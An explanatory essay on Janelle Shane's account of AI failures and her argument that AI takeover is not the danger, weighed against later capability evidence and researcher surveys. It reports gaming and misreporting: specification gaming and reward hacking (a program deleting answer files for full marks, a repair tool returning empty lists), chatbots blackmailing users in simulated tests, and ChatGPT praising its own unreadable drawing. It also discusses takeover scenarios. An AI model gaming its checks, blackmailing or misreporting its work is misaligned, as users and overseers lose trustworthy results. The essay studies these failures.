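# Janelle Shane on superintelligence fears and present-day AI failures

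## Who is Janelle Shane, and how does she explain AI going wrong?

Janelle Shane is an optics researcher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for a general audience. On her blog, AI Weirdness, she experiments with AI programs, publishes the strangest results and uses them to explain how the programs work. In 2019 she argued in a book and a TED talk that AI does harm mostly by solving the wrong problem, and that machines that turn on their makers are science fiction.

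Shane's interest in AI dates to 2002, when she was about to start at Michigan State University and heard Erik Goodman lecture on evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a design through repeated random change and selection. In an interview for Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes* (2020), she recalled one of Goodman's stories about a program that searched for the most stable arrangement of atoms in a molecule. It put every atom at the same point in space, because nobody had ruled that out. Shane earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and became a laser scientist. Her projects have included experiments for the space station and a virtual-reality arena for mantis shrimp.

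Shane told VentureBeat that she started her blog during her doctorate and at first posted mostly electron microscope pictures. Then she came across cookbook recipes that Tom Brewe had generated with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, and she wanted more of them. According to Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, she has blogged about such networks since 2016. Her book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, takes its title from a pickup line that one of them generated. She was still blogging in November 2026, when she reviewed the optics of a cartoon weapon in *Laser Light Cannon* (Shane, 2026).

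### A goal in place of instructions

Shane begins by contrasting two ways of making a program. In ordinary programming, a person works out every step and writes it down as a rule. Her example in the book is the knock-knock joke. The programmer writes a template with two blanks and supplies a list of names and matching punchlines, and the computer fills in the blanks. A machine learning program is instead given a goal and some data, and arrives at its own rules by trial and error.

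Shane follows one joke-writing program through its training. It started with random letters, then compared each batch of guesses with real jokes and adjusted its internal settings slightly to bring the next batch closer. It improved early on by printing almost nothing except spaces and the letter k, since some of those characters were bound to be right. Later it produced "ock", then the standard opening lines. For a while it ended every joke with the punchline from one joke about a cow with no lips. Nobody wrote these patterns into the program, and they have nothing to do with humour. Each one lasted as long as it brought the output closer to the examples.

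A system's *objective* is the measurable goal it learns to achieve, such as a game score, a distance to cover or a set of examples to match. Trial and error selects attempts by this measure alone, so a wish the designer didn't build into it has no effect. In her TED talk, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, Shane describes giving a program a list of paint colours in the hope of attractive new names. It produced "Turdly" and "Gray Pubic". These names met the program's objective, which was to imitate the letter combinations in the list.

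She explains chatbots in the same way. She told Scientific American that their training rewards text that is probable and sounds correct. That reward doesn't depend on whether the text is accurate. She also described to Penumbric a text generator that answered trivia questions fairly well but then wrote that a horse has four eyes, "two on the outside and two on the inside".

### The tower, the list and the aircraft

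In April 2018 Shane gathered some of her favourite failures in "When algorithms surprise us", a post on AI Weirdness. She drew on *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and some fifty other researchers released that year and published in a journal in 2020. They had asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chosen 32 anecdotes to print, with the people behind them as co-authors. One anecdote closely resembles Goodman's atoms. William Punch, also of Michigan State, reports a search for low-energy forms of carbon that piled all the atoms onto one point.

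The three cases below come from evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate a population of candidates, score each one, copy the high scorers with small random changes, and repeat this many times. The scoring rule, called a fitness function, is the objective. Sometimes a candidate meets the literal objective in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* when the objective is a reward signal, a number the system receives for its actions.

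In 1994 Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving the joints. He wanted them to develop ways of moving across the ground, such as walking on legs or crawling like a snake, and scored them on average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid, then toppled, and some added a somersault for extra distance. A thin tower of height *h* that topples without slipping shifts its centre of mass sideways by about *h*/2, so a taller creature could score a higher speed without using any limbs. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. In her TED talk, Shane changes the task to getting from Point A to Point B, which makes the story neater without affecting the point.

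A similar experiment by Peter Krcah shows that fixing the scoring once may not be enough. Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall and standing still. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. The new winners, whose scores were nearly ten times better, did not jump either. They were long poles with a heavy head, and they kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they fell.

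**The sorter that returns nothing.** Shane's post describes an algorithm that was supposed to sort a list of numbers but deleted the list instead. Lehman and colleagues give a slightly different version. In theirs, a system called GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and its objective is the number of tests the repaired program passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program with a bug. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time. This passed because the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, and an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

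In another experiment in the collection, programs were evolved to match correct answers stored in text files. One program actually deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave full marks to every program in that generation.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a system that stops aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop, and the simulator gave an attempt a higher score when it recorded less mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected a long search but got near-perfect results almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator stored each number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for that space rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does.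 Because of this overflow, the simulator could record no force at all for a landing that, as Shane remarks, would kill the pilot in reality.

Feldt's goal of low stress was reasonable, but the code that calculated the stress had an error, whereas Sims and the GenProg testers had chosen measures that left out part of what they wanted. Lehman and colleagues therefore list the tower and the sorter under misspecified fitness functions, and the aircraft under bugs that evolution brings to light.

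The collection's first-hand accounts are strong evidence that these things happen, but they don't show how often. The editors picked what they call a "greatest hits" selection and had no count of the experiments that ran as planned. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers mean to select and what they do select. They also report that in the program-repair cases, a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to working programs.

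### Sheep, fish and rulers

A system can also fail when its objective is sound. In *shortcut learning*, it relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Shane found a case while testing a Microsoft product that captions photographs. It reported sheep in empty green fields, but labeled sheep in cars as cats or dogs, and sheep on leashes as dogs. She inferred that the program had learned to treat grass as a sign of sheep, though she says she could not be certain. Her method was still a good one because it tested the grass and the animal separately.

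The example in her TED talk has more direct evidence. Researchers trained a program to recognise a tench, a kind of fish, and then had it highlight the parts of a picture that it used. It highlighted human fingers, because anglers prize the tench as a trophy and many of the training pictures showed somebody holding one up.

Such stories deserve checking. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory versions of a story about an army's neural network that learned to detect the weather or the time of day instead of tanks, and concludes that it probably never happened. Shane's skin-cancer example has a real source, but the usual telling overstates it. In her book, she writes that a Stanford University team found it had trained a "ruler detector instead" of a cancer detector, because many of the tumours in its pictures had been photographed next to rulers. She told Gizmodo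 that the algorithm was looking for rulers instead of tumours. In *AI and the ruler*, Alex (2023) quotes a version that goes further, in which the ruler was the most influential thing the model looked for.

The Stanford researchers describe a more modest effect. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast that doctors tend to measure only the lesions that worry them. Rulers therefore appeared more often with cancer in the data, and the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. He gave the same account in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* and called it a small example of the biases that data can introduce. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) wrote in a journal commentary, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, that the algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". In these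 statements, the researchers don't give the size of the effect or claim that the algorithm relied on the ruler instead of the lesion.

The original study makes "instead" even harder to defend. In *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) tested their network against at least 21 dermatologists on biopsy-proven pictures it hadn't been trained on, and it performed about as well as the dermatologists did. A program that detected only rulers could match that result only if rulers in the test pictures separated cancers from harmless lesions about as well as a specialist can. Rulers may still have helped, since the doctors who took the test pictures could have had the same habit. The safe conclusion is that a ruler made the network more likely to classify a lesion as cancer, by an unknown amount.

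### One word for two kinds of failure

Shane calls all of these shortcuts. Her book lists "sneaky shortcuts" among its warning signs of an AI failure, with the ruler as the leading example and a biased hiring system as another. In the 2018 post, she uses the word for the tower, the list and the aircraft. Researchers usually distinguish specification gaming from shortcut learning because the two have different causes and need different fixes.

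Suppose that 1 card payment in 100 is fraudulent and a fraud detection system's objective is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Over 10,000 payments, a system that always answers "no fraud" is right 9,900 times, so it is 99% accurate but useless, because it misses all 100 frauds. A system that catches 90 of the frauds but wrongly flags 200 honest payments makes 210 mistakes and scores 97.9%, so the objective ranks it below the useless one. Testing on new payments would not reveal the problem, because the useless system would still score 99%. The solution is a better measure. For a similar task, detecting cancer, Esteva and colleagues reported sensitivity, the share of cancers that the network caught, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it cleared. The system that never reports fraud scores 100% for specificity but 0% for sensitivity, which makes its failure clear.

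Unlike GenProg's tests, the objective in the sheep example matched what the designers wanted, because it rewarded correct labels. The problem was in the training pictures, and it became apparent when Shane supplied different ones. More varied training data is the natural remedy there, but no number of extra test lists would have exposed GenProg's empty output as long as the tests checked only order.

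The boundary between misspecified objectives and shortcut learning is not always clear. In the same chapter on misspecified objectives as the tower, Lehman and colleagues include an experiment in which simulated creatures had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The two always appeared in turn, and the networks that evolved ignored the objects and alternated between eating and refusing. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem. This is shortcut learning by the definitions above.

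Shane has a reason to pass over the distinction, since she traces both failures to the same lack of understanding. She told VentureBeat that a neural network has no context for the problem it is trying to solve, so it takes everything literally. In both cases, she advises people never to trust the system to know what they asked for, and to look closely at what it has done. This lack of understanding is also why she says today's AI is not smart enough to rebel.

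## Why does she say AI takeover is not the danger?

Shane argues that AI systems understand too little to take over. She first made this argument in 2019, when text generators still lost track of a recipe before finishing it, and repeated it with new examples until October 2023.

### Worms, Mars and fire

In the first chapter of her book, Shane lists what people picture when they think of an AI disaster: machines that refuse orders, decide to kill all humans or build terminator robots. She writes that all of these stories assume critical thinking and a humanlike understanding of the world, which AI will lack "for the foreseeable future". She then cites Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu and who compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. Mars could have too many people one day, but nobody lives there yet, so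 the comparison is a reason to postpone the worry for as long as the forecast that such AI is far off holds.

The book's introduction reduces her view to five "principles of AI weirdness". In the extract in Outlook Business' *The Weird World of AI*, they amount to this:

1. AI is dangerous because it is "not smart enough", and not because it is too smart.
2. It has "the approximate brainpower of a worm".
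3. It doesn't really understand the problem that people want it to solve.
4. It will still do exactly what they tell it to do, or at least try.
5. It will take "the path of least resistance".

Shane concludes that AI takeover is not the danger because AI has a small brain and lacks understanding, so it meets its literal objective by the easiest route it finds. She adds that her experiments taught her what AI probably won't be able to do "in my lifetime or yours", a bolder forecast than "the foreseeable future".

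In *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, Shane says AI has the computing power of an earthworm, or at most a single honeybee, and probably less. A program can identify a pedestrian in a picture, she says, but only as a collection of lines and textures. It cannot turn against humans because it has no concept of what a human is. Around the time her book came out, she said on the University of Colorado Boulder podcast *Artificial intelligence can love you, kill you, but can’t replace you* that real AI was much less complicated than Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and was unlikely to become complicated "anytime soon".

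The worm comparison shows how little context these programs had, but it is a poor guide to what a system can do. Chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, as Shane herself points out, and the early ones ran on far weaker computers than those of 2019.

She also compared AI to fire when Neely-Cohen interviewed her for The Believer soon after the book appeared. AI is a tool with good and harmful uses, she said, and it "does not have an internal directive to kill the humans". She found it odd that people talk about training AI to be ethical, when nobody ever promised to do that with fire. She also said that readers often thanked her for curing their fear of Skynet. Fire is an awkward comparison for reassuring people, though, because it kills people without any malice.

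In Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, from November 2019, Shane expected that AI would become an increasingly sophisticated tool but would still need people to wield it and edit its output, as translators do when they start from a machine's draft. She also said she had tried to write a book that would still be true in five or ten years by looking for patterns that had lasted since the early days of the field.

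### The squirrel and Sydney

By 2022, text generators could hold a conversation, and some produced text about having feelings. Language Log's *Sentient AI* relates that in June of that year the Washington Post reported on Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who thought the company's chatbot program LaMDA had come to life. Lemoine had interviewed it about its experience of being conscious.

Shane replied with an experiment in *Interview with a squirrel*, a post on AI Weirdness. She used GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. (Her post mistakenly says that Lemoine's interview was also with GPT-3.) She wrote an introduction saying the reporter was talking to an advanced AI that was secretly a squirrel, then wrote the reporter's questions and let GPT-3 fill in the answers. GPT-3's answer for the squirrel was that being one was very exciting, with plenty of running, jumping and food. In other interviews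 it generated answers for a tyrannosaurus, which denied wanting to eat its visitors, and for the Chicago River, which said it didn't mind the green dye on St Patrick's Day.

Shane admits she asked leading questions and says that people who interview a "conscious AI" do the same. GPT-3 was trained on online text with many examples of how people expect a conscious AI to talk, so a suitable prompt makes it continue in that style.

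Shane's reasoning fits the standard rule that a statement supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a leading prompt would get conscious and unconscious systems alike to say "I am conscious" 95% of the time. Hearing those words should then leave the listener's opinion unchanged. The experiment makes such equal rates plausible, because GPT-3 described lives that it certainly did not have. This result is not evidence that a system lacks an inner life, and Shane doesn't claim that it is.

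She applied the same idea to talk of rebellion. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It called its alter ego Sydney and, according to Los Angeles Times' *Bing and other AI programs are meant to behave like humans* (2023), described mayhem it might cause. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him. "It's all a mirror of science fiction," Shane said a few weeks later in Marketplace's *With modern chatbots, AI weirdness reaches new heights*. She explained that developers train a chatbot to imitate internet text, then try to make it predict a web page where a user talks with a helpful chatbot. As a conversation grows longer and the user keeps asking about feelings, a science fiction story becomes a more likely setting, so the program writes the robot's lines.

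Later evidence supports her account of where such behaviour comes from. Chatbots from several companies blackmailed users in simulated tests, and IFLScience's *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, traced the behaviour to how fiction portrays AI. But this explanation is less comforting for blackmail than for Sydney's declaration of love. Sydney could only produce text, and the reader could close the window. A program that can send emails and run code may do real damage by acting out a story, whether or not it intends to.

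### Chess problems and laundry problems

Shane gave her fullest account of what AI can't do in a talk in Dallas on 17 October 2023, published as G-Research's *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane* (2023). She divided tasks into "chess problems", which are narrow and well defined, and "laundry problems", which need a broad understanding of the world. She said people tend to misjudge which is which because they admire skill at chess and look down on housework, so they assume a machine that can beat a grandmaster could easily fold a shirt. One company set out to build a robot that would wash, dry and fold clothes, then reduced the plan to folding alone, and still failed.

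Two experiments by engineers at Nvidia, a chip maker, illustrate the difference. The engineers trained the same kind of image generator on two sets of pictures. One set showed human faces, tightly cropped and at a fixed angle, and the program learned to make passable new ones. The other showed cats in many poses and places. The program produced cats with inconsistent numbers of legs, and it added lettering to some pictures because its examples included captioned jokes.

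The practical lesson was to turn broad tasks, like doing laundry, into narrow ones, like playing chess, wherever possible. Shane said nobody should ask an AI to run a whole search for a new drug, but experts can narrow the task to finding molecules that bind to one protein, then test the results in a laboratory.

Shane put human language among the laundry problems. Transcription and predictive text handle common phrases well but make mistakes with specialised ones. More importantly, working out what somebody really wants from a request takes the same broad knowledge as housework. In her view, a chatbot gets by without that knowledge by having learned what a good answer usually looks like. She asked ChatGPT to draw the word "lies" in keyboard characters. It produced an unreadable drawing, praised the drawing's accuracy and insisted that it clearly spelled "lies". When she pasted the same drawing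 into a new conversation, ChatGPT read it as "hello". She also cited reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did much worse on exams published after its training data ended than on older ones, which suggested that it had memorised many of the answers.

These examples shaped her replies when the audience asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. She said that nobody even knew how to define intelligence, that researchers she had read thought there was quite a bit of time, and that AGI was not close. She called it "far, very far away as a concern" because much of what looked like understanding was shortcuts and surface appearance.

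Put as an argument, her case has three premises:

1. An AI takeover would require a humanlike understanding of the world.
2. Today's AI is narrow and has no such understanding.
3. AI will not gain it for a long time.

If all three claims are true, takeover is not a danger that deserves attention now. Shane uses the squirrel and Sydney examples to help defend her claim about today's AI, by explaining away conversations that seem to contradict it.

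### Does a catastrophe need understanding?

Shane says in her TED talk that AI "can be really destructive and not know it", and mentions recommendation systems that spread conspiracy theories because these attract clicks.

A case in Shane's book comes closer to a conflict. In 1997 some programmers had their programs play tic-tac-toe against each other remotely, on a board of infinite size. One program evolved a strategy of placing its mark an enormous distance away, and it suddenly began to win every game. The opposing computer would run out of memory trying to represent such a large board, then crash and forfeit. The winning program had disabled its opponents without any concept of an opponent or a crash. Shane also imagines a robot whose job is to keep people out of a dangerous hallway during a fire. It learns that it can do this perfectly by killing everybody, which follows its instructions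 but shows no understanding of people.

The harm in such cases depends on what the system controls and how quickly someone can stop it. The tic-tac-toe program could ruin only a game, and the programmers could still work out what had happened and change the rules. A takeover would have to succeed against people who notice it, resist and try something else. One lucky exploit would hardly be enough. It would probably take skill at many different tasks, including predicting what people will do.

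In this weaker form, Shane's premise is plausible. The word "humanlike" is harder to justify, because a chess program beats grandmasters without thinking about chess as they do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still held in August 2026 that AI does not think or reason as humans do, according to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Machine learning*. Even if Mitchell is right, a system that reaches good decisions differently from humans is no less capable. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether AI is still narrow.

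### Is AI still narrow?

Shane uses "narrow" strictly, to mean an AI that has one job. In her book she writes, "The narrower the task, the smarter the AI seems," and explains that a neural network that learns a second task tends to forget the first.

The leading systems of late 2026 are not narrow in this sense. The same general-purpose models write prose, prove theorems, build software and solve unfamiliar puzzles. They can also write book reviews, which seemed out of reach in 2020. In its review of Shane's book, Physics World (2020) remarked that programs could summarise a sports match but that book reviews were beyond them, "at least for now".

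In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In Shane's classification, that makes it a chess problem, with fixed rules and a clear test of success. The proof shows how far AI can now go on such problems, but it is weaker evidence about how well AI can handle tasks like laundry.

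Software is a less clear-cut case, because tests can check whether a program runs, but a large project also involves thousands of choices that no test covers. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. The task was better defined than most because the existing program showed in detail what the new one should do. OpenAI's figures cover more varied work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

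ARC-AGI-3 is the test that bears most directly on Shane's third principle. It places a system in small game-like worlds without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal as well as reach it. When the test came out, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every world and that the best models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026). These worlds are much simpler than a household, and each has a definite solution, but solving them requires working out an unstated goal, which is what Shane said AI could not do.

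Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got different results when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. ChatGPT had similarly praised its own unreadable drawing in 2023.

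Shane also said in Dallas that she wasn't sure anybody could stop chatbots from inventing details. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since measured how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can evidently greatly reduce the problem, but one of the strongest models in the world still guesses in most such cases.

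These results refute the claim that AI is narrow, so the worm comparison fails too. The distinction between chess and laundry is more defensible as a matter of degree. Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer, and less reliable when a task is open-ended and success depends on judgement.

### The forecasts

Epoch's findings are also a reason to doubt that AGI had arrived by late 2026, at least if matching people includes matching them at a skilled job. Shane therefore had good reason to say in 2023 that it did not exist. The claim that AGI was "very far away" is much harder to defend after three years in which models went from failing at keyboard drawings to proving famous conjectures. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Ng's comparison with Mars assumes that people will have ample time to prepare once the problem becomes apparent, and progress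 this fast undermines that assumption even for someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely.

Shane's last known statement on AGI is from October 2023. In a later interview with Scientific American, she did not discuss AGI, but said that AI still made the same kinds of mistakes as at the very beginning and that generative AI was a bad choice for anything that needs a correct answer. Her 2024 posts in ooh.directory's listing of *AI Weirdness* are about image tools, and her November 2026 post is about a cartoon laser. These sources don't show whether she would still apply her 2023 view to today's systems.

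She made one other forecast in Dallas that events have tested. When an audience member asked about self-driving cars, which she considered a broad problem, she said they worked well in many situations but blocked emergency crews because they couldn't follow specific instructions in a chaotic scene. She suggested they might suit a tightly controlled setting such as a track, "maybe a train". When asked, she said she would not get into one that day.

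Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. By 2025 it had extended the service to Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. City streets are far less controlled than a track, so she was too pessimistic on this point. But Waymo did follow something like her advice about narrowing a problem. Its cars stay in areas the company has mapped in detail, and a car that can't interpret a scene can request guidance from a person.

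## Which dangers does she put first, and do fears of superintelligence distract from them?

Shane gives priority to the harm AI does when people rely on it for decisions it makes badly, such as whom to hire or whether a mushroom is safe to eat. In October 2023 she suggested that calls to pause AI could distract from this harm, and said that most researchers found the scenario behind those calls irrelevant. Surveys contradict much of what she said about researchers, and there is little evidence of such distraction.

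### Four signs of AI doom

In her book, Shane lists "four signs of AI doom" and applies them to an imaginary start-up. The company's software analyses short video interviews and picks out the most promising job candidates.

One warning sign is that the problem is too hard. To judge an interview well, the software would have to follow jokes, tone and cultural references, and allow for disability. If a candidate mentions this week's news and the training data are a year old, the software can't understand the remark and may mark the candidate down.

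Another is that the software may solve a different problem from the one its designers had in mind. The start-up wants the best candidates, but its data show whom managers liked in the past, so the software looks for similar people. Shane notes that American managers tend to favour résumés with white men's names, even when the managers are women or belong to a minority. In the Dallas talk that G-Research published, she described a system meant to predict strokes that picked out accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies as signs of risk. People with these entries in their records have seen a doctor. The system was predicting whose strokes doctors would detect, which depends on access to health care.

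The third sign is that the software can take shortcuts. Preferring white men is much easier for it than weighing a candidate's words. If the company filmed all its successful candidates with the same camera, it might even select people by the camera details stored in the video file.

The last sign is flawed data. If managers have made biased decisions, software that imitates them perfectly will be biased too, so a high accuracy score doesn't show that the software is fair. Shane adds that the other three signs usually indicate problems with the data as well. Her list is therefore more useful as a set of questions to ask about a product than as a list of four separate causes of failure.

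### Amazon, YouTube and the Tesla crash

Amazon ran into several of these problems at once. In *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, Shane explains that the company trained a résumé-sorting program on the résumés of people it had already hired. The program learned to avoid applicants who had gone to women's colleges or whose résumés contained the word "women", as in "women's soccer team". She said in Dallas that even without such clues the program could use subtle differences in word choice, and Amazon gave up on it. Removing an applicant's gender does little if a program can infer it from the rest of the résumé, and a program trained to match biased choices becomes more accurate by reproducing the bias.

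Shane describes a different fault in the recommendation systems on Facebook and YouTube. She says their objective is to increase clicks and views, and that promoting conspiracy theories and bigotry is one way to do it. She explains how this harm can arise but gives no figures for its size. A company that earns money from clicks has less reason to notice the problem than Amazon, which had its own reason to want a better sorter.

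Shane's account of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 needs a correction. She says in her TED talk that the driver used Autopilot on city streets, although Tesla had designed it for highways. A truck drove out in front of the car, which failed to brake. Shane suggests that the AI had learned to recognise trucks from behind, as they appear on a highway, and mistook the side of this one for a road sign.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crash happened on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, as a truck was turning left across the car's path. Tesla's guidance was to use Autopilot on limited-access highways, where vehicles cannot cross the traffic, but this highway had side roads that allowed them to. Shane is therefore wrong about the city streets but right that the driver was using the system where it was not meant to be used. The Board also found that the system was not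 designed to identify a truck crossing its path, which fits her general explanation but not her detail about the road sign.

The Board gave people a larger role in causing the crash than Shane does. It blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the driver disengage for long periods. Misplaced trust is Shane's main theme, so the Board's account supports her broader argument better than her own version does.

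### Text that sounds correct

Generative AI's fluent text gave people a new reason to trust AI when they shouldn't. Shane told Scientific American that toxicologists had found dangerous advice in chatbots' answers about poisons. In Dallas she showed that a plant-advice chatbot, asked for good deadly nightshade recipes, had suggested a tea, which would be lethal. She also described AI-generated foraging books that tell readers to identify mushrooms by taste, and a lawyer's court filing with invented cases, judges and airlines. Academics had told her that people asked them for papers they never wrote.

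She tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot on the greatest hits of her own blog. It correctly named the paint colour "Turdly", but it turned her "chocolate chocolate chicken cake" into a "chocolate chicken cake" and credited her with fake news headlines and slogans she had never generated. A reader who didn't know the blog could not have told the correct answers from the false ones.

Shane admitted to Scientific American that she had not foreseen the mushroom books. She hadn't expected people to sell text like that for a quick profit, or buyers to put up with it.

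Her favourite example of a rare case is a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. It was the first known since before the internet, so image-description programs had almost certainly never learned from a picture of one. Shane tried two of them on a photograph of it. InstructBLIP's description omitted the plain coat but added two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella. Google's Bard mentioned the giraffe's spots several times and described how they were distributed.

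A program that always guesses that a giraffe has spots will score well on average, because nearly all of them do, but it will be wrong about the rare giraffe without spots. Shane said disabled people had told her they recognised this pattern from the way automated systems treat them.

She calls the underlying problem "a fundamental mismatch". People want these programs to retrieve information, but their training doesn't reward that. The guessing rates that Artificial Analysis measured in late 2026, from 4% to 59%, are a good test of how fundamental the mismatch is. If two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate gives 236 false answers and the one with a 4% rate gives 16.

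All these models learned to predict text, so prediction alone can't explain such a wide gap. Shane is right that predicting text does not in itself reward accuracy, but wrong if by "fundamental" she means that nothing can be done about it. But the better model in this example still leaves 384 questions unanswered, and a low rate on factual questions doesn't guarantee that a model will detect a missing set of spots.

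### What she would do about it

Shane advises developers to narrow the task, check the output and make sure the system can fail safely and often. If a problem is broad and mistakes are serious for even a few people, she would not use AI. She happily uses it for voicemail transcription, where she can listen to the message if the text makes no sense.

To check a program, she recommends experiments like one she described in Dallas. Researchers got access to a program that judged people from video and found that a bookcase in the background strongly influenced its verdict. She told VentureBeat that anyone can run 10,000 loan applications or résumés through an algorithm and look for trends, which nobody could do with a human manager. But changing one word, such as "women's", in otherwise identical résumés will expose a program that reacts to that word, not one that has picked up subtler differences.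 To detect those, testers also have to compare men and women with similar qualifications, which requires a fair measure of qualifications.

Shane wants companies to publish the results. In her book, she accepts that careful work could produce a hiring program less biased than human managers, but says that without published figures "we can be pretty sure that bias is still there". She told VentureBeat that she would like to see some standardised process required for vetting these algorithms, and she welcomed the European Parliament's efforts to regulate them. In Dallas, she supported labels on AI-generated media. She holds the people who deploy a system responsible because she thinks the algorithm has no agency.

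### Did most researchers find the scenario irrelevant?

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. When somebody in Dallas asked why the industry wanted to stop work and regulate first, Shane said the idea might distract from regulation that protects existing rights. She noticed that the line between acceptable and too powerful seemed to fall just beyond what companies already had, and wondered if some of them wanted to block competitors. She said the debate was focusing on a science fiction scenario that most researchers in the field "don't think is relevant".

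A large survey was under way that very month. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups:

| Event that researchers judged | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
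| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Many respondents seem to have considered the scenario relevant. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. In answer to another question, 54% called alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, either very important or among the most important problems in the field.

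The exact percentages deserve less trust. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. The respondents also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They gave AI even odds of being able to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

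Some of their answers support Shane's view. Of the respondents, 86% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 71% about AI making economic inequality worse. About 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research. Respondents generally did not consider alignment more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. They were split on the speed of progress, with 35% most optimistic about humanity's future if it were slower and 38% if it were faster.

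Researchers' answers to open questions are closer to Shane's view. A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 researchers, and Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most are not. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a second-hand account by Intelligibberish, explains that the team let researchers name their own worries. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still mention misinformation first when asked what worries them.

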